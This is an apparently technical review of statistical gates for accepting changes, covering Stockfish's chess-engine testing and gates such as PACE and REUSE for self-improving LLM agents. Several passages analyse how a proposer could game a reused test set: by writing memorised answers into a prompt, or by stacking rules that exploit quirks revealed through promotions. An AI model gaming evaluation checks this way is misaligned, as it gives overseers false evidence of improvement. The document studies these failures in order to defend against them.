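A change must normally pass two tests. The short time control gives each side 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the long one gives 60 seconds plus 0.6. Both use 5% error rates and stopping limits of ±2.94, but their hypotheses differ:

| Test | H₀: true gain | H₁: true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Short time control | 0 | 2 |
| Long time control | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Simplification, either time control | −1.75 | 0.25 |

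These gains are in normalised Elo, which is the average lead per game divided by the standard deviation of a game's result, multiplied by about 347. With this unit, the expected length of a test does not depend on the opening collection or the share of draws. In the June test, 2 normalised points equalled about 1 ordinary Elo point, or 0.15 percentage points of score.

For small differences like these, a good approximation to the LLR is

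LLR ≈ N × (t₁ − t₀) × (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2),

where N is the number of games, t is the observed lead divided by its standard deviation per game, and t₀ and t₁ are the values under the two hypotheses. The June test had N = 219,712 and t = 0.00522, with t₀ = 0 and t₁ = 2/347 = 0.00576. The formula gives 2.96, the value that Fishtest reported when the change passed. The change then passed the long test after 53,988 games.

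Because the two hypotheses are always 2 points apart, the chance that a change with a true gain of x passes is about

1 / (1 + 19^(m − x)),

where m is the midpoint between the hypotheses. The last column of the next table assumes that a change has the same true gain at both time controls.

| True gain (normalised Elo) | Passes the short test (%) | Passes the long test (%) | Passes both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
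| −1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | under 0.01 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 50 | 19 | 9 |
| 2 | 95 | 81 | 77 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 99 | 99 |

Of 1,000 worthless changes, about 50 would pass the short test, but probably no more than one or two would pass both. The long test reduces false promotions because it uses new games and a higher standard. It also rejects many real improvements. A change worth 1 normalised point has only a 9% chance of getting through.

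This precision requires many games. A short test takes about 160,000 on average if the true gain is 0 or 2, and about 260,000 if it is 1, where the evidence favours neither hypothesis. A change described in *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026) made the program slightly faster without changing its choice of moves. It needed 480,448 games to pass, with a measured gain of about 0.7 ordinary Elo points. The number of games is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the hypotheses, so a test of 0 against 10 points would need a twenty-fifth as many as a test of 0 against 2. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends these wider bounds for weaker engines, which still have larger improvements available.

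Stockfish's error rates apply to each test, not to the project as a whole. The guide also lets contributors combine two small changes that narrowly failed and retest them as one. This gives failed ideas another chance to pass by luck, and the guide limits combinations to two changes, each as simple as a new value for one constant.

### Simplifications and slower games

Contributors who remove code face an easier test, because simpler code is worth having even if the program plays no better. A simplification with no effect on strength passes each test about 90% of the time. *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) records a change that passed the long test with 65,927 wins and 65,943 losses.

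The easier test can let small losses build up. A simplification that weakens Stockfish by half a normalised point has about a 46% chance of passing at both time controls, and twenty of these would add up to a total loss of 10 points. Stockfish's developers therefore also test overall progress regularly, which can reveal the combined effect of losses too small to detect individually.

Results at the two time controls sometimes differ. A set of new search parameters in *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) failed the short test with 27,616 wins and 27,719 losses, but its developer reports that the gain grows as the games get slower. A rule requiring every change to pass the short test first would have rejected it. In the report's notation, each time control defines its own distribution Q, and a change can raise V on one without raising it on the other.

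The choice of openings can also affect the result. The forum discussion *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening* quotes a Stockfish maintainer who found one change whose measured Elo differed considerably between the unbalanced openings and an older, more balanced set. He still considered the unbalanced set a success overall.

### A lead on three seeds

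An automated research campaign in 2026 on computer players for a route-building strategy game used far fewer starting positions. The operators compared each changed player with a frozen version, using the same maps, hands, seats and random seeds. They ran 7,776 valid two-player games but often tested a change on only a few seeds.

One change made the players put more pressure on a single opponent. It gained 0.47 points in a short test on three seeds but lost 0.69 points in a test on six seeds with twice the search budget. Deeper search may have let the opponent find better replies, but the operators warn against concluding this because the second test also used different seeds and a different game length. The first result may have been luck.

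Another change altered how the players estimated the cost of reaching high ground. The changed version led by 0.84 points on three groups of seeds (95% interval −5.17 to +6.84). Instead of promoting it, the operators tested it again on twelve new seeds, where it trailed by 0.35 points (interval −1.10 to +0.39). Neither result shows a real difference, but a greedy gate would have promoted the change after the first test.

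The interval is wide because there are few seeds. Games on the same map with the same hands tend to favour the same player, so playing more of them adds little information about other maps. Stockfish avoids this by spreading its games over a large collection of openings.

The campaign promoted no changes. The operators also found that in one batch the program had used its default search budget of 800 instead of the 60 they had requested. They excluded all 864 games, since a statistical test cannot correct for the wrong settings.

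### What a match against a predecessor misses

The gates of AlphaGo Zero and Stockfish estimate how often a candidate beats the version before it. In the notation of the first section, V is the expected score against that one opponent, but users may care about other opponents or about something other than winning.

A program can beat its predecessor without becoming stronger in general. Suppose that program B beats A in 60% of games, C beats B in 60%, and A beats C in 60%. A loop that promotes each winner could cycle through the three programs, recording a gain of about 70 Elo points each time. After thirty promotions, it would have recorded a total gain of about 2,100 points and returned to program A. A more precise test would not help, because each program does beat the one it replaces.

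Complete circles may be rare among strong engines, but results can depend heavily on the pairing. In the mailing-list discussion *CGOS source on github*, a participant describes pairs of Go programs that enter the same complicated opening in perhaps 30% of their games. One program has a blind spot in that opening and repeatedly starts at a disadvantage. A candidate that won 80% of these games and half of the rest would score 59% and pass AlphaGo Zero's gate about 94% of the time, yet it might have no advantage against any other opponent.

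A match will not reveal a weakness that the candidate and incumbent share if neither exploits it. Silver and colleagues acknowledged a related problem when they rated AlphaGo Zero. They anchored the scale to the results of earlier AlphaGo versions against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings from games between programs alone would have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

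Testing against a wider range of opponents gives some protection against overfitting. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes QZero, a Go program that continually tests its latest network against a pool of older ones. This can expose a network that beats its predecessor but no longer plays well against earlier styles. But all the networks in the pool come from the same training run, so they may share a weakness that these matches don't reveal. The Stockfish team reports that version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18, which also compares versions of a single engine. Stockfish's results in championships against other engines are a better check on whether its gains carry over to different opponents.

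Even those championships measure only playing strength. People also use Stockfish to analyse positions, where it matters whether the engine can find a forced checkmate. A change in *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) passed the short test but failed the long one, with 19,423 wins and 19,519 losses. The developers still accepted the change, which raised the number of checkmates found in a separate set of 6,554 positions from 3,337 to 3,437.

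## PACE: a test for each proposed change

PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) is a promotion gate for self-improving agents that have only a few dozen questions with known answers and reuse them in every round. Stockfish's developers, by contrast, can play 160,000 games to judge one small change. ZayxShawn, an independent researcher, tested PACE with a set of 40 questions.

On a set of 40 questions, one extra correct answer raises the score by 2.5 points, which is enough for greedy promotion. If a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and their results differ on eight questions, the candidate will score higher about 36% of the time. A loop that tries 50 such candidates will therefore promote about 18 of them. A candidate that is truly 2.5 points better scores higher only about half the time, so the greedy rule also rejects many good changes.

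### A bet on each disagreement

PACE runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. Each remaining question is a discordant pair, which the candidate either wins or loses. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, its chance of winning a pair is at most one half.

The gate turns these results into a betting game. An imaginary player starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on the candidate before every discordant pair. The player's wealth, E, becomes

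E × (1 + λ) after a win and E × (1 − λ) after a loss.

ZayxShawn used λ = 0.5, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the player cannot expect to finish with more than the original unit. Rising wealth is therefore evidence that the candidate is better. Statisticians call this kind of running measure an e-process. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022) that it remains valid whenever and for whatever reason the tester stops.

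PACE promotes the candidate once the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of promoting a useless candidate. The rule relies on Jean Ville's 1939 proof that, in a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α is at most α. For example, if α is 0.05, the wealth must reach 20 times its starting value. If 1,000 players each start with one unit and stop if they reach 20, their combined wealth still averages 1,000 units because the game is fair, so on average no more than 50 of them can reach 20. This limit covers the whole game, however often the tester checks the wealth.

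With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6. Each loss cancels about 1.7 wins. After 20 pairs, the wealth is 41 with 16 wins and four losses, but 13.7 with 15 wins and five losses.

A sign test, which counts the wins in a fixed number of pairs, would accept 15 wins out of 20. PACE requires one more win because it allows testing to stop early. Over 20 pairs, both rules approve a candidate that is only as good as the current system about 2.1% of the time. But a candidate that wins 75% of pairs in the long run passes the sign test 62% of the time and PACE 53%.

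PACE is closely related to the sequential probability ratio test that Stockfish uses. With a bet of 0.5, the player's wealth is exactly the likelihood ratio in a test of this kind that compares a 75% chance of winning each pair with a 50% chance. Unlike Stockfish's test, PACE has no lower limit at which it rejects a candidate, so a clearly failing candidate still has to attempt all the questions.

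### A planted improvement

ZayxShawn tested the gate on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models stayed fixed and solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, while a separate language model proposed one edit to their system prompt in each round. The gate used the same 40 questions throughout. Another 120 questions, which the gate never used, served as an audit. A promotion counted as false if accuracy on the audit questions did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

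In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt so that each run had one large improvement for the proposer to find. The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation in the last column. The experiment did not include the 0.5-billion-parameter model because it could not solve the problems even without the harmful instruction.

| Model | Rule | Promotions per run | False (%) | Harmful (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
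|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42 | 33 | +57 ± 3 |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | +57 ± 4 |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30 | 10 | +54 ± 30 |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | +74 ± 4 |

PACE promoted only the planted improvement. Greedy promotion reached the same accuracy as PACE with the smaller model, despite its false promotions, but with the larger model some greedy runs ended much worse than others. ZayxShawn thinks the 20-point difference between the averages is within the noise of five runs, and sees more consistent results as the main benefit of PACE.

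A gain of more than 50 points is very easy to detect. A paired test with a fixed number of questions also promoted only the planted improvement and reached the same accuracy as PACE. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using some significance test, but does not show that the e-process is better at selecting changes than a simpler test. PACE used about 18% fewer question evaluations than greedy promotion.

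Five promotions without an error are also a small sample. If PACE's true rate of false promotions were 45%, five runs with one promotion each would still show no errors about 5% of the time. PACE made no false promotions in similar runs on SVAMP, another arithmetic benchmark, or when ZayxShawn varied α from 0.01 to 0.10 and the number of questions from 20 to 80. But all of these runs also contained a planted improvement, usually a very large one.

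With a milder planted fault, the available gain was about 18 points. Greedy promotion achieved all of it, but 17% of its promotions were false. PACE achieved 14 points with no false promotions. This shortfall is not surprising, because PACE cannot promote a candidate until it has won at least eight more pairs than it has lost, a lead of 20 points on a set of 40 questions. A true gain of 18 points produces an average lead of only about seven questions.

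### Runs with no real gain

The other experiment had no planted improvement. The agents now chose their words partly at random, as deployed agents often do, so the same agent could score differently each time it took the test. The audit switched this randomness off. Each model had three runs.

| Model | Greedy promotions per run | Greedy promotions that were false (%) | Change in accuracy, greedy (points) | PACE promotions per run |
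|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82 | −4.9 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72 | −3.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Over the nine runs, greedy promotion made about 148 changes, a fixed-length paired test made three, and PACE made two. The audit apparently labelled both of PACE's changes false. On SVAMP and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, greedy promotion made 12 to 16 changes per run, 67 to 93% of them false, and PACE made none.

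The harm from these changes is less certain than their number. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points across three runs, which gives a 95% interval for the change in accuracy of about −12 to +3 points. For the largest model, none of the greedy promotions raised accuracy, but accuracy did not fall overall, so nearly all of them must have made no difference.

The audit can also mislabel individual changes. If two versions give different results on a fifth of the 120 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4 points. A useless edit could easily look like an improvement of 2 or 3 points, and a small improvement could look useless. These errors make the exact percentages unreliable, but they hardly affect the comparison between 148 promotions and two.

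ZayxShawn notes that greedy promotion also changes almost nothing when an agent is already close to its best score and the task depends little on the prompt. The many promotions in this experiment are probably due in large part to random variation in the agents' answers.

### Larger models and missed improvements

All of ZayxShawn's evidence comes from one family of small models, one proposer and edits to a prompt. Gao and colleagues later tested PACE with two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, while developing their own gate. They used three benchmarks, 200 validation examples and a harness with many editable parts. They ran each of the six combinations of model and benchmark five times, for 30 rounds each time.

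Across the six combinations, 35 to 65% of the greedy rule's promotions brought no improvement, with an average of 46%. For PACE, the share was zero in five combinations and 7% in the sixth. But PACE accepted only 4 to 16% of the real improvements that the proposer offered, compared with 38 to 60% for the greedy rule.

Greedy promotion finished with a higher score than PACE in four of the six combinations, and its average gain was 23.6 points, against 22.4 for PACE. Its true score was less steady, falling by as much as 5 points from an earlier peak in a typical run, while PACE's hardly fell. The greedy rule's false promotions did not clearly make the final agents worse, because it also kept many more good changes. PACE looks more valuable if the agent is in use while it improves, or if somebody has to review every change.

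The size of the bet limits what PACE can detect. With the default bet, λ = 0.5, wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the discordant pairs. In the first section's example, the candidate is truly 2 points better than the incumbent and the two get different results on a fifth of cases, so the candidate wins 55% of the discordant pairs. With the default bet, it has at most a 16% chance of ever passing, even with unlimited questions. A bet of 0.1 suits this candidate best, but the candidate would still need about 600 discordant pairs on average, or 3,000 questions, to pass.

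ZayxShawn recommends a higher α or more questions when real gains are likely to be small and missing one is worse than a false promotion. By this calculation, a loop in this situation should also use a smaller bet.

### The error rate applies to one candidate

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false promotion for each candidate separately, but PACE sets no limit for the run as a whole. If a loop tests 100 useless candidates with α = 0.05, it may make up to five false promotions on average.

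ZayxShawn also tried a gate that adjusts its threshold across rounds to control the overall share of false discoveries. It was too strict and sometimes missed even the planted improvement. At an error level of 1%, it produced no gain in a setting where PACE gained 58 points. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a related gate but counts each change against a fixed error budget.

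The theorem also assumes that a useless candidate has no more than an even chance of winning each pair, whatever happened on earlier pairs. Reusing the questions can break this assumption. Suppose a proposer has learned the correct answers to eight questions that the incumbent gets wrong on the coin-toss benchmark from the first section. The proposer adds these answers to the prompt, and the candidate wins eight pairs in a row and passes. The candidate is no better on new questions, and the betting calculation cannot detect this.

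PACE does block the slower route to a perfect score on that benchmark, in which the proposer corrected one answer per round. An edit that changes a single answer can win only one pair, so it would never pass. But a proposer that reads full records of failures, as many harness loops allow, could correct eight answers at once.

ZayxShawn does not claim that the theorem covers the effect of reuse, and leaves that question to experiment. The evidence so far is encouraging. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, a simplified version of PACE made four false promotions, while greedy promotion made 75. PACE still cannot detect shortcuts that work across the whole benchmark.

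### Regimes: a held-out gate without a margin

A simpler safeguard is to test each change on held-out questions without checking for statistical significance. Nakajima (2026) did this in *Regimes* with an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. The questions came from LongMemEval-S, a 500-question benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them and wrote the repairs.

The loop sorts failed questions by cause, and each repair targets the relevant part of the agent, such as its ranking of old messages or its reading instructions. The repair must first reduce that kind of failure on 50 search questions without lowering the overall score. The repaired agent then answers 100 held-out questions, and the gate promotes the repair if accuracy on them is at least as high as before.

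Nakajima repeated the experiment on five random splits of the benchmark. The table compares the final agent with the original one on the held-out questions. Its last column applies PACE's bet of 0.5 to the same results. A value of 20 in that column would pass.

| Split | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Questions fixed | Questions broken | Promotions | Wealth under PACE's bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
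| 5 | 78 | 88 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 43 |
| 7 | 74 | 82 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 11 | 77 | 83 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 23 | 71 | 76 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 101 | 78 | 79 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0.3 |

Scores rose by 5 to 10 points on four of the five splits. The agents from those four splits fixed 36 questions in total and broke seven, which suggests a real gain, although the splits overlap because they come from the same 500 questions. Only the result on split 5 would be certain to pass PACE. With a held-out set of this size, a strict gate could therefore have rejected useful improvements.

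The held-out gate rejected only two of the 44 proposed repairs, although Nakajima credits it in the abstract with rejecting many overfitted ones. One repair failed a check of its code and 27 failed on the search questions, so only 16 reached the held-out questions. The 27 did not work well enough even on the questions for which the model wrote them, so most of the rejections were not cases of overfitting.

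The held-out questions were more useful for measuring how much of a gain was real. In an earlier run, the score on the search questions rose by 18 points, but the held-out score rose by only 4. The gate still promoted the whole repair, including the parts that did not help on new questions.

Such parts can cause wrong answers. On split 7, the loop promoted a list of reading instructions that raised accuracy by 8 points. One instruction was always to use the most recent value for a certain category of question. This made the agent fail a question about how many times the user had worn a pair of shoes, which required adding up several occasions. Stockfish's rule of testing each idea separately would have given the loop a chance to keep the good instructions and drop this one.

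On split 101, the agent had failed only six of the 50 search questions, so there was little left to repair. The loop nevertheless promoted six changes. Nakajima gives results for the five that changed the reading instructions:

| Promotion | Reported gain (points) | Questions fixed | Questions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 7 | 6 |
| Second | +7 | 9 | 2 |
| Third | +9 | 13 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 5 | 5 |
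| Fifth | +1 | 7 | 6 |

Nakajima describes each figure as a gain over the version just before it. But the figures add up to 18 points, while the final agent was 1 point better than the original. The last row also exactly matches the total for the whole run, as does the last promotion on split 5. This would make sense if the figures were gains over the original agent, in which case the fourth promotion lowered the score by 9 points. On either reading, the gate accepted changes that fixed and broke almost equal numbers of questions.

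Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping the loop once further promotions no longer bring clear gains. The higher threshold would help only a little. If a useless repair changes the results on 13 questions, as in the comparison for split 101, it passes the original gate 50% of the time and a 2-point threshold 29% of the time. Under PACE, a repair with 11 or more wins out of 13 would pass regardless of their order, while one with fewer could pass only if its wins came early.

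The loop also used the same 100 questions for every promotion on a split. Nakajima acknowledges that this can inflate the results and suggests testing the final agent on a third set that neither the proposer nor the gate has used.

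## REUSE: one error budget for a whole run

PACE sets no limit on errors over a whole run. According to *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), the chance of at least one bad approval can then approach 100%, even if every update gets new test data. A stricter gate limits the chance of any false promotion in the run. With an error budget of 5%, at least 95% of runs should contain no false promotions, however many candidates they test.

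### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a gate of this kind, the Statistical Gödel Machine. It replaces the Gödel machine's proof that a change is beneficial with a statistical test, and each test uses up part of a fixed error budget. The simplest method divides the budget evenly. If the budget is 5% and a run has 200 rounds with eight candidates each, each of the 1,600 tests is allowed a 0.05/1,600, or 1 in 32,000, chance of wrongly approving a candidate. These chances add up to 5%, so the chance of any wrong approval during the run is at most 5%, even if the tests are related.

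An even split gives hopeless candidates as much of the error budget as promising ones. The current version of the Statistical Gödel Machine therefore screens candidates first and uses the budget only when one reaches a confirmation test. The k-th confirmation test may use α/[k(k+1)], where α is the total budget. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the total never exceeds 5%. Sengupta uses an earlier version of this rule in a larger control system, but has not proved that the whole system is safe.

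In simulated runs of 40 rounds, Wu and colleagues compared the shared budget with a simpler gate that allows a 5% error rate in each test. At least one useless change got through in 0.15 to 0.20% of runs with the shared budget and in 3.35 to 3.95% with the simpler gate. But the shared budget also blocked more good changes. It accepted 5.0 good changes per run instead of 5.4 in one setting with large improvements available, and 0.3 instead of 1.3 when the improvements were small. Nearly all the useless changes it kept out would have had no effect, so blocking them did not make up for the lost improvements, and the final systems were worse than with the simpler gate in all four settings.

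Wu and colleagues also used the gate to choose learning rates for an image classifier. The gate promoted the first change, which won 3,941 comparisons and lost 954. It rejected the second, which had looked 0.4 points better on development images but won 401 comparisons and lost 405. A gate with a 5% error in each test would have made the same two decisions. The paper's first version reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on another image benchmark, CIFAR-100. The rewritten version reports a gain of 1.5 points from matched runs and treats the early experiments as exploratory.

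For each confirmation in the classifier experiment, the system waited until the candidate was final, then drew 25,000 images at random from a pool of 49,968. The test is valid for accuracy on that pool, but a candidate that had memorised the pool would also pass. REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), a gate proposed by Sun and colleagues, is designed to give a guarantee about new cases while reusing the same test set in every round.

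### Counting what the proposer could have learned

REUSE tests candidates on a fixed set S of n cases. The proposer may use any other development data, but it has no access to the cases in S or to any score on them. After each round, the only feedback it receives is which candidate, if any, the gate promoted.

This lets us count everything the proposer could have learned about S. If it writes one candidate per round, then before the third round it has seen one of four histories: no promotions, a promotion in the first round only, in the second only, or in both. Anyone who knew its development data and random choices could work out, without looking at S, which candidate it would write after each history. The first three rounds therefore allow 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible comparisons between a candidate and an incumbent.

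All seven are fixed before anyone looks at S, so an ordinary statistical test is valid for each. If the gate corrects for seven tests, the correction also covers whichever three the run actually performs. The Ladder's guarantee uses a similar count.

The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of candidates. If the gate has made p promotions before round t, they could have happened in any p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have selected any of K candidates. That gives C(t−1, p) × K^p histories, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1. In round 50, after three promotions with eight candidates per round, there are 18,424 × 512 histories, or about 9.4 million. Each history leads to eight new candidates, so the gate has to allow for about 75 million comparisons.

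### One round of REUSE

For a pass/fail test, each round proceeds as follows:

1. The proposer writes K candidates, using development data and the list of earlier decisions.
2. The gate runs each candidate and the incumbent on S. It counts the cases that only the candidate passes, n₊, and those that only the incumbent passes, n₋.
3. It calculates a sign-test p-value, which is the probability of at least n₊ heads in n₊ + n₋ tosses of a fair coin.
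4. A candidate passes if its p-value is no higher than half of its share of the error budget, δ(t, p). If several pass, the gate promotes the one with the largest average gain on S.
5. The gate uses the other half of δ(t, p) to calculate a lower limit for the promoted candidate's true gain. If the limit is positive, the gate adds it to a running certificate of improvement.
6. The proposer receives the decision and nothing else.

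The share of the budget for each comparison is

δ(t, p) = α × w(t) × v(p) / [C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where w(t) = 1/[t(t+1)] and v(p) = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)].

The denominator is the number of possible comparisons in round t after p promotions, so those comparisons together receive α × w(t) × v(p). The weights w(t) add up to 1 over all rounds, and v(p) over all numbers of promotions, so the total cannot exceed α. By the union bound, the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities. With α = 0.05, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

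The certificate is valid under the same 5% budget. If three promotions have lower limits of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5 points, the certificate is 0.9 points. The negative limit counts as zero because the sign test has already shown that the promoted candidate is better.

Like PACE, this gate blocks the proposer that corrected one answer per round on the coin-toss benchmark. With eight candidates per round, a first-round candidate needs at least 11 wins, even if it has no losses. A proposer that flipped 11 random answers would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of winning all 11.

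### How large a gain must be

Let d be the share of cases on which candidate and incumbent get different results. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest gain the gate can reliably detect is approximately

√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n).

The table assumes a 5% budget, eight candidates per round and different results on 10% of cases.

| Point in the run | Error allowed per comparison | Detectable gain, 10,000 cases (points) | Detectable gain, 2,000 cases (points) |
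|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 in 640 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Round 50, no promotions yet | 1 in 816,000 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Round 50, three promotions | 1 in 77 trillion | 2.6 | 5.7 |

A candidate with a true gain of this size passes roughly 70% of the time. The allowed error falls by a factor of about 120 billion between the first and last rows, but the required gain only a little more than doubles, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm.

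Three promotions raise the threshold more than 49 rounds without a promotion do, so the gate works best when the system improves in a few large steps. If there had been 13 promotions by round 200, the next one would need a gain of about 4.3 points, even with 10,000 cases.

Few agent benchmarks are large enough for this. Suppose a loop compares one new harness at a time with the current one on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the two get different results on a fifth of the tasks. The first promotion would need a true gain of about 15 percentage points.

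### Why the threshold has to rise

If a proposer submits eight useless, independent candidates in each of 200 rounds, the luckiest of the 1,600 scores on average about 3.4 standard errors above the incumbent. A fixed threshold of three standard errors would let at least one of them through about 88% of the time. A higher fixed threshold would only delay the first false promotion.

Promotions create a larger problem because they reveal which changes happen to raise the score on S. Suppose a proposer adds a rule that helps on some tasks and hurts equally on others, so that it has no effect on population performance V. The proposer combines the rule with a small real improvement, chosen so that the candidate passes only if the rule happens to raise its score on S. Each promoted candidate is really better, but its promotion also reveals a quirk of S. After P such promotions, the proposer strengthens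 all P rules at once without adding any real improvement.

If each of the P rules leads on S by *a* standard errors, their combined lead is P × *a*. The random variation in the total grows only as √P, so the new candidate leads by *a*√P standard errors. With 16 rules that each lead by two standard errors, the candidate leads by eight without being any better. The majority-vote attack on Kaggle's leaderboard works in much the same way.

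Sun and colleagues use these constructions to prove that, for one class of gates, the evidence required must grow with the number of candidates and promotions. The part that depends on promotions must grow roughly as P × ln(Kt/P), and REUSE's requirement grows at about the same rate. The proof uses scores that can take many values, so the result may not hold for every pass/fail gate. It also concerns the worst possible proposer, and a real one may get much less information from each decision.

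### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset that describes patches of forest by 54 features such as elevation and soil type. The task was to predict whether a patch had one type of tree cover. In each round, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight candidate changes to the settings of a standard machine-learning program. Each candidate could alter at most two settings, such as the learning rate or the features used.

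Each run lasted 200 rounds. The program trained on 50,000 examples, and the proposer received results on 20,000 development examples. The gate reused 2,000 or 10,000 other examples in every round. Another 50,000 examples, which no method used in its search, gave an estimate of each promotion's true gain.

The researchers compared eight methods, with 30 runs of each at both test sizes. Best-of-K promoted whichever candidate had the largest positive gain on S. SICA-style search used the same rule but also showed the proposer the best earlier versions. DGM-style, elite and niche-elite search each chose a version from an archive to edit. PACE-style testing used a fixed-size test with a 5% error for each candidate. The even split divided 5% equally among all 1,600 possible tests.

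| Method | Final gain, 2,000 cases (points) | Promotions per run, 2,000 cases | False promotions in 30 runs, 2,000 cases | Optimism gap, 2,000 cases (points) | Final gain, 10,000 cases (points) | False promotions in 30 runs, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 | 7.19 | 71 |
| SICA-style | 6.36 | 12.3 | 72 | 0.34 | 6.56 | 62 |
| DGM-style | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 | 0.06 | 4.03 | 18 |
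| Elite | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 0.47 | 6.85 | 59 |
| Niche-elite | 6.46 | 12.3 | 71 | 0.40 | 6.37 | 44 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Even split | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 7.19 | 0 |

With 2,000 cases, 19% of best-of-K's promotions were false, but its final gain differed from REUSE's by only 0.02 points (standard error 0.25). With 10,000 cases, PACE-style testing also matched REUSE and made only three false promotions in 30 runs.

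The count of false promotions depends on noisy held-out scores. If two versions disagree on 2% of the 50,000 held-out examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.06 points. Some promotions labelled false may therefore have been tiny improvements. Noise of this size cannot explain the largest losses, which reached 0.89 points for best-of-K and 1.44 for DGM-style search.

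REUSE made no false promotions in 30 runs, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10% per run, so the theorem gives a stronger assurance than this result alone. Sun and colleagues also tried eleven ways of dividing the budget, with ten runs of each, and none of the 317 promotions was false.

### Why REUSE did better than the even split

The even split performed poorly with 2,000 cases because few individual changes were large enough to pass. REUSE avoided this by testing far less often. Its proposer worked on a draft. The loop updated this draft using the development examples and submitted it to S only occasionally. In ten further runs with 2,000 cases, the gate tested an average of 4.3 drafts per run and promoted 2.9.

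A draft could combine several small improvements before its test. In the main experiment with 2,000 cases, promotions under REUSE gained about 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.5 under best-of-K.

Infrequent testing also kept REUSE's p-value limit less strict. Only tests on S count as rounds in the formula, and K is 1 when the gate tests a single draft. On its fourth test after three promotions, REUSE requires a p-value below 1 in 16,000. That is close to the even split's limit of 1 in 32,000 and far less strict than the limits for round 50 in the earlier table.

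In another experiment, Sun and colleagues ran REUSE without drafts. The proposer edited the incumbent directly, and the gate tested one candidate on S in every round. This version made fewer promotions per run than the even split: 1.0 versus 1.3 with 2,000 cases, and 3.3 versus 6.5 with 10,000. REUSE's advantage in the main experiment therefore came from the development data and the drafts, which the other gates could also have used. The experiment did not include an even split or PACE-style test with the same drafts.

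The Covertype experiment also does not show that counting histories was necessary, because the even split made no false promotions at either test size, even though it makes no allowance for adaptive dependence. The candidates had only eleven settings, one of them a fixed random seed, and no way to store the answers to particular test cases. Even for best-of-K, the optimism gap was only 0.43 points on a gain of about 7. Sun and colleagues have not yet tried REUSE on a harness, which has more room to fit its test.

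Luck or the way REUSE searched also contributed to the equal final scores. In four of its 30 runs with 2,000 cases, REUSE gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while none of the other seven methods gained more than 7.44 in any run. In the remaining 26 runs, REUSE averaged 6.5 points and best-of-K averaged 7.0 on the same seeds. This comparison is not fair, because it removes the best runs of only one method, but it shows that REUSE's typical run finished slightly behind. A gate cannot create better candidates, so the four large gains probably came from drafts that had moved several changes away from the incumbent.

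### What the gate added when the final scores were equal

An operator who cares only about the final system would have gained almost nothing from REUSE on Covertype. Best-of-K is simpler, and its harmful promotions did so little damage that later improvements outweighed it.

As with PACE, the gate is more useful if people use the system while it improves or if someone must review every change. A reviewer would examine about three changes instead of 13. If researchers study the promoted changes to learn what works, best-of-K's record would mislead them about one change in five. REUSE's record is more reliable, although a promoted draft may still include a useless edit alongside several good ones.

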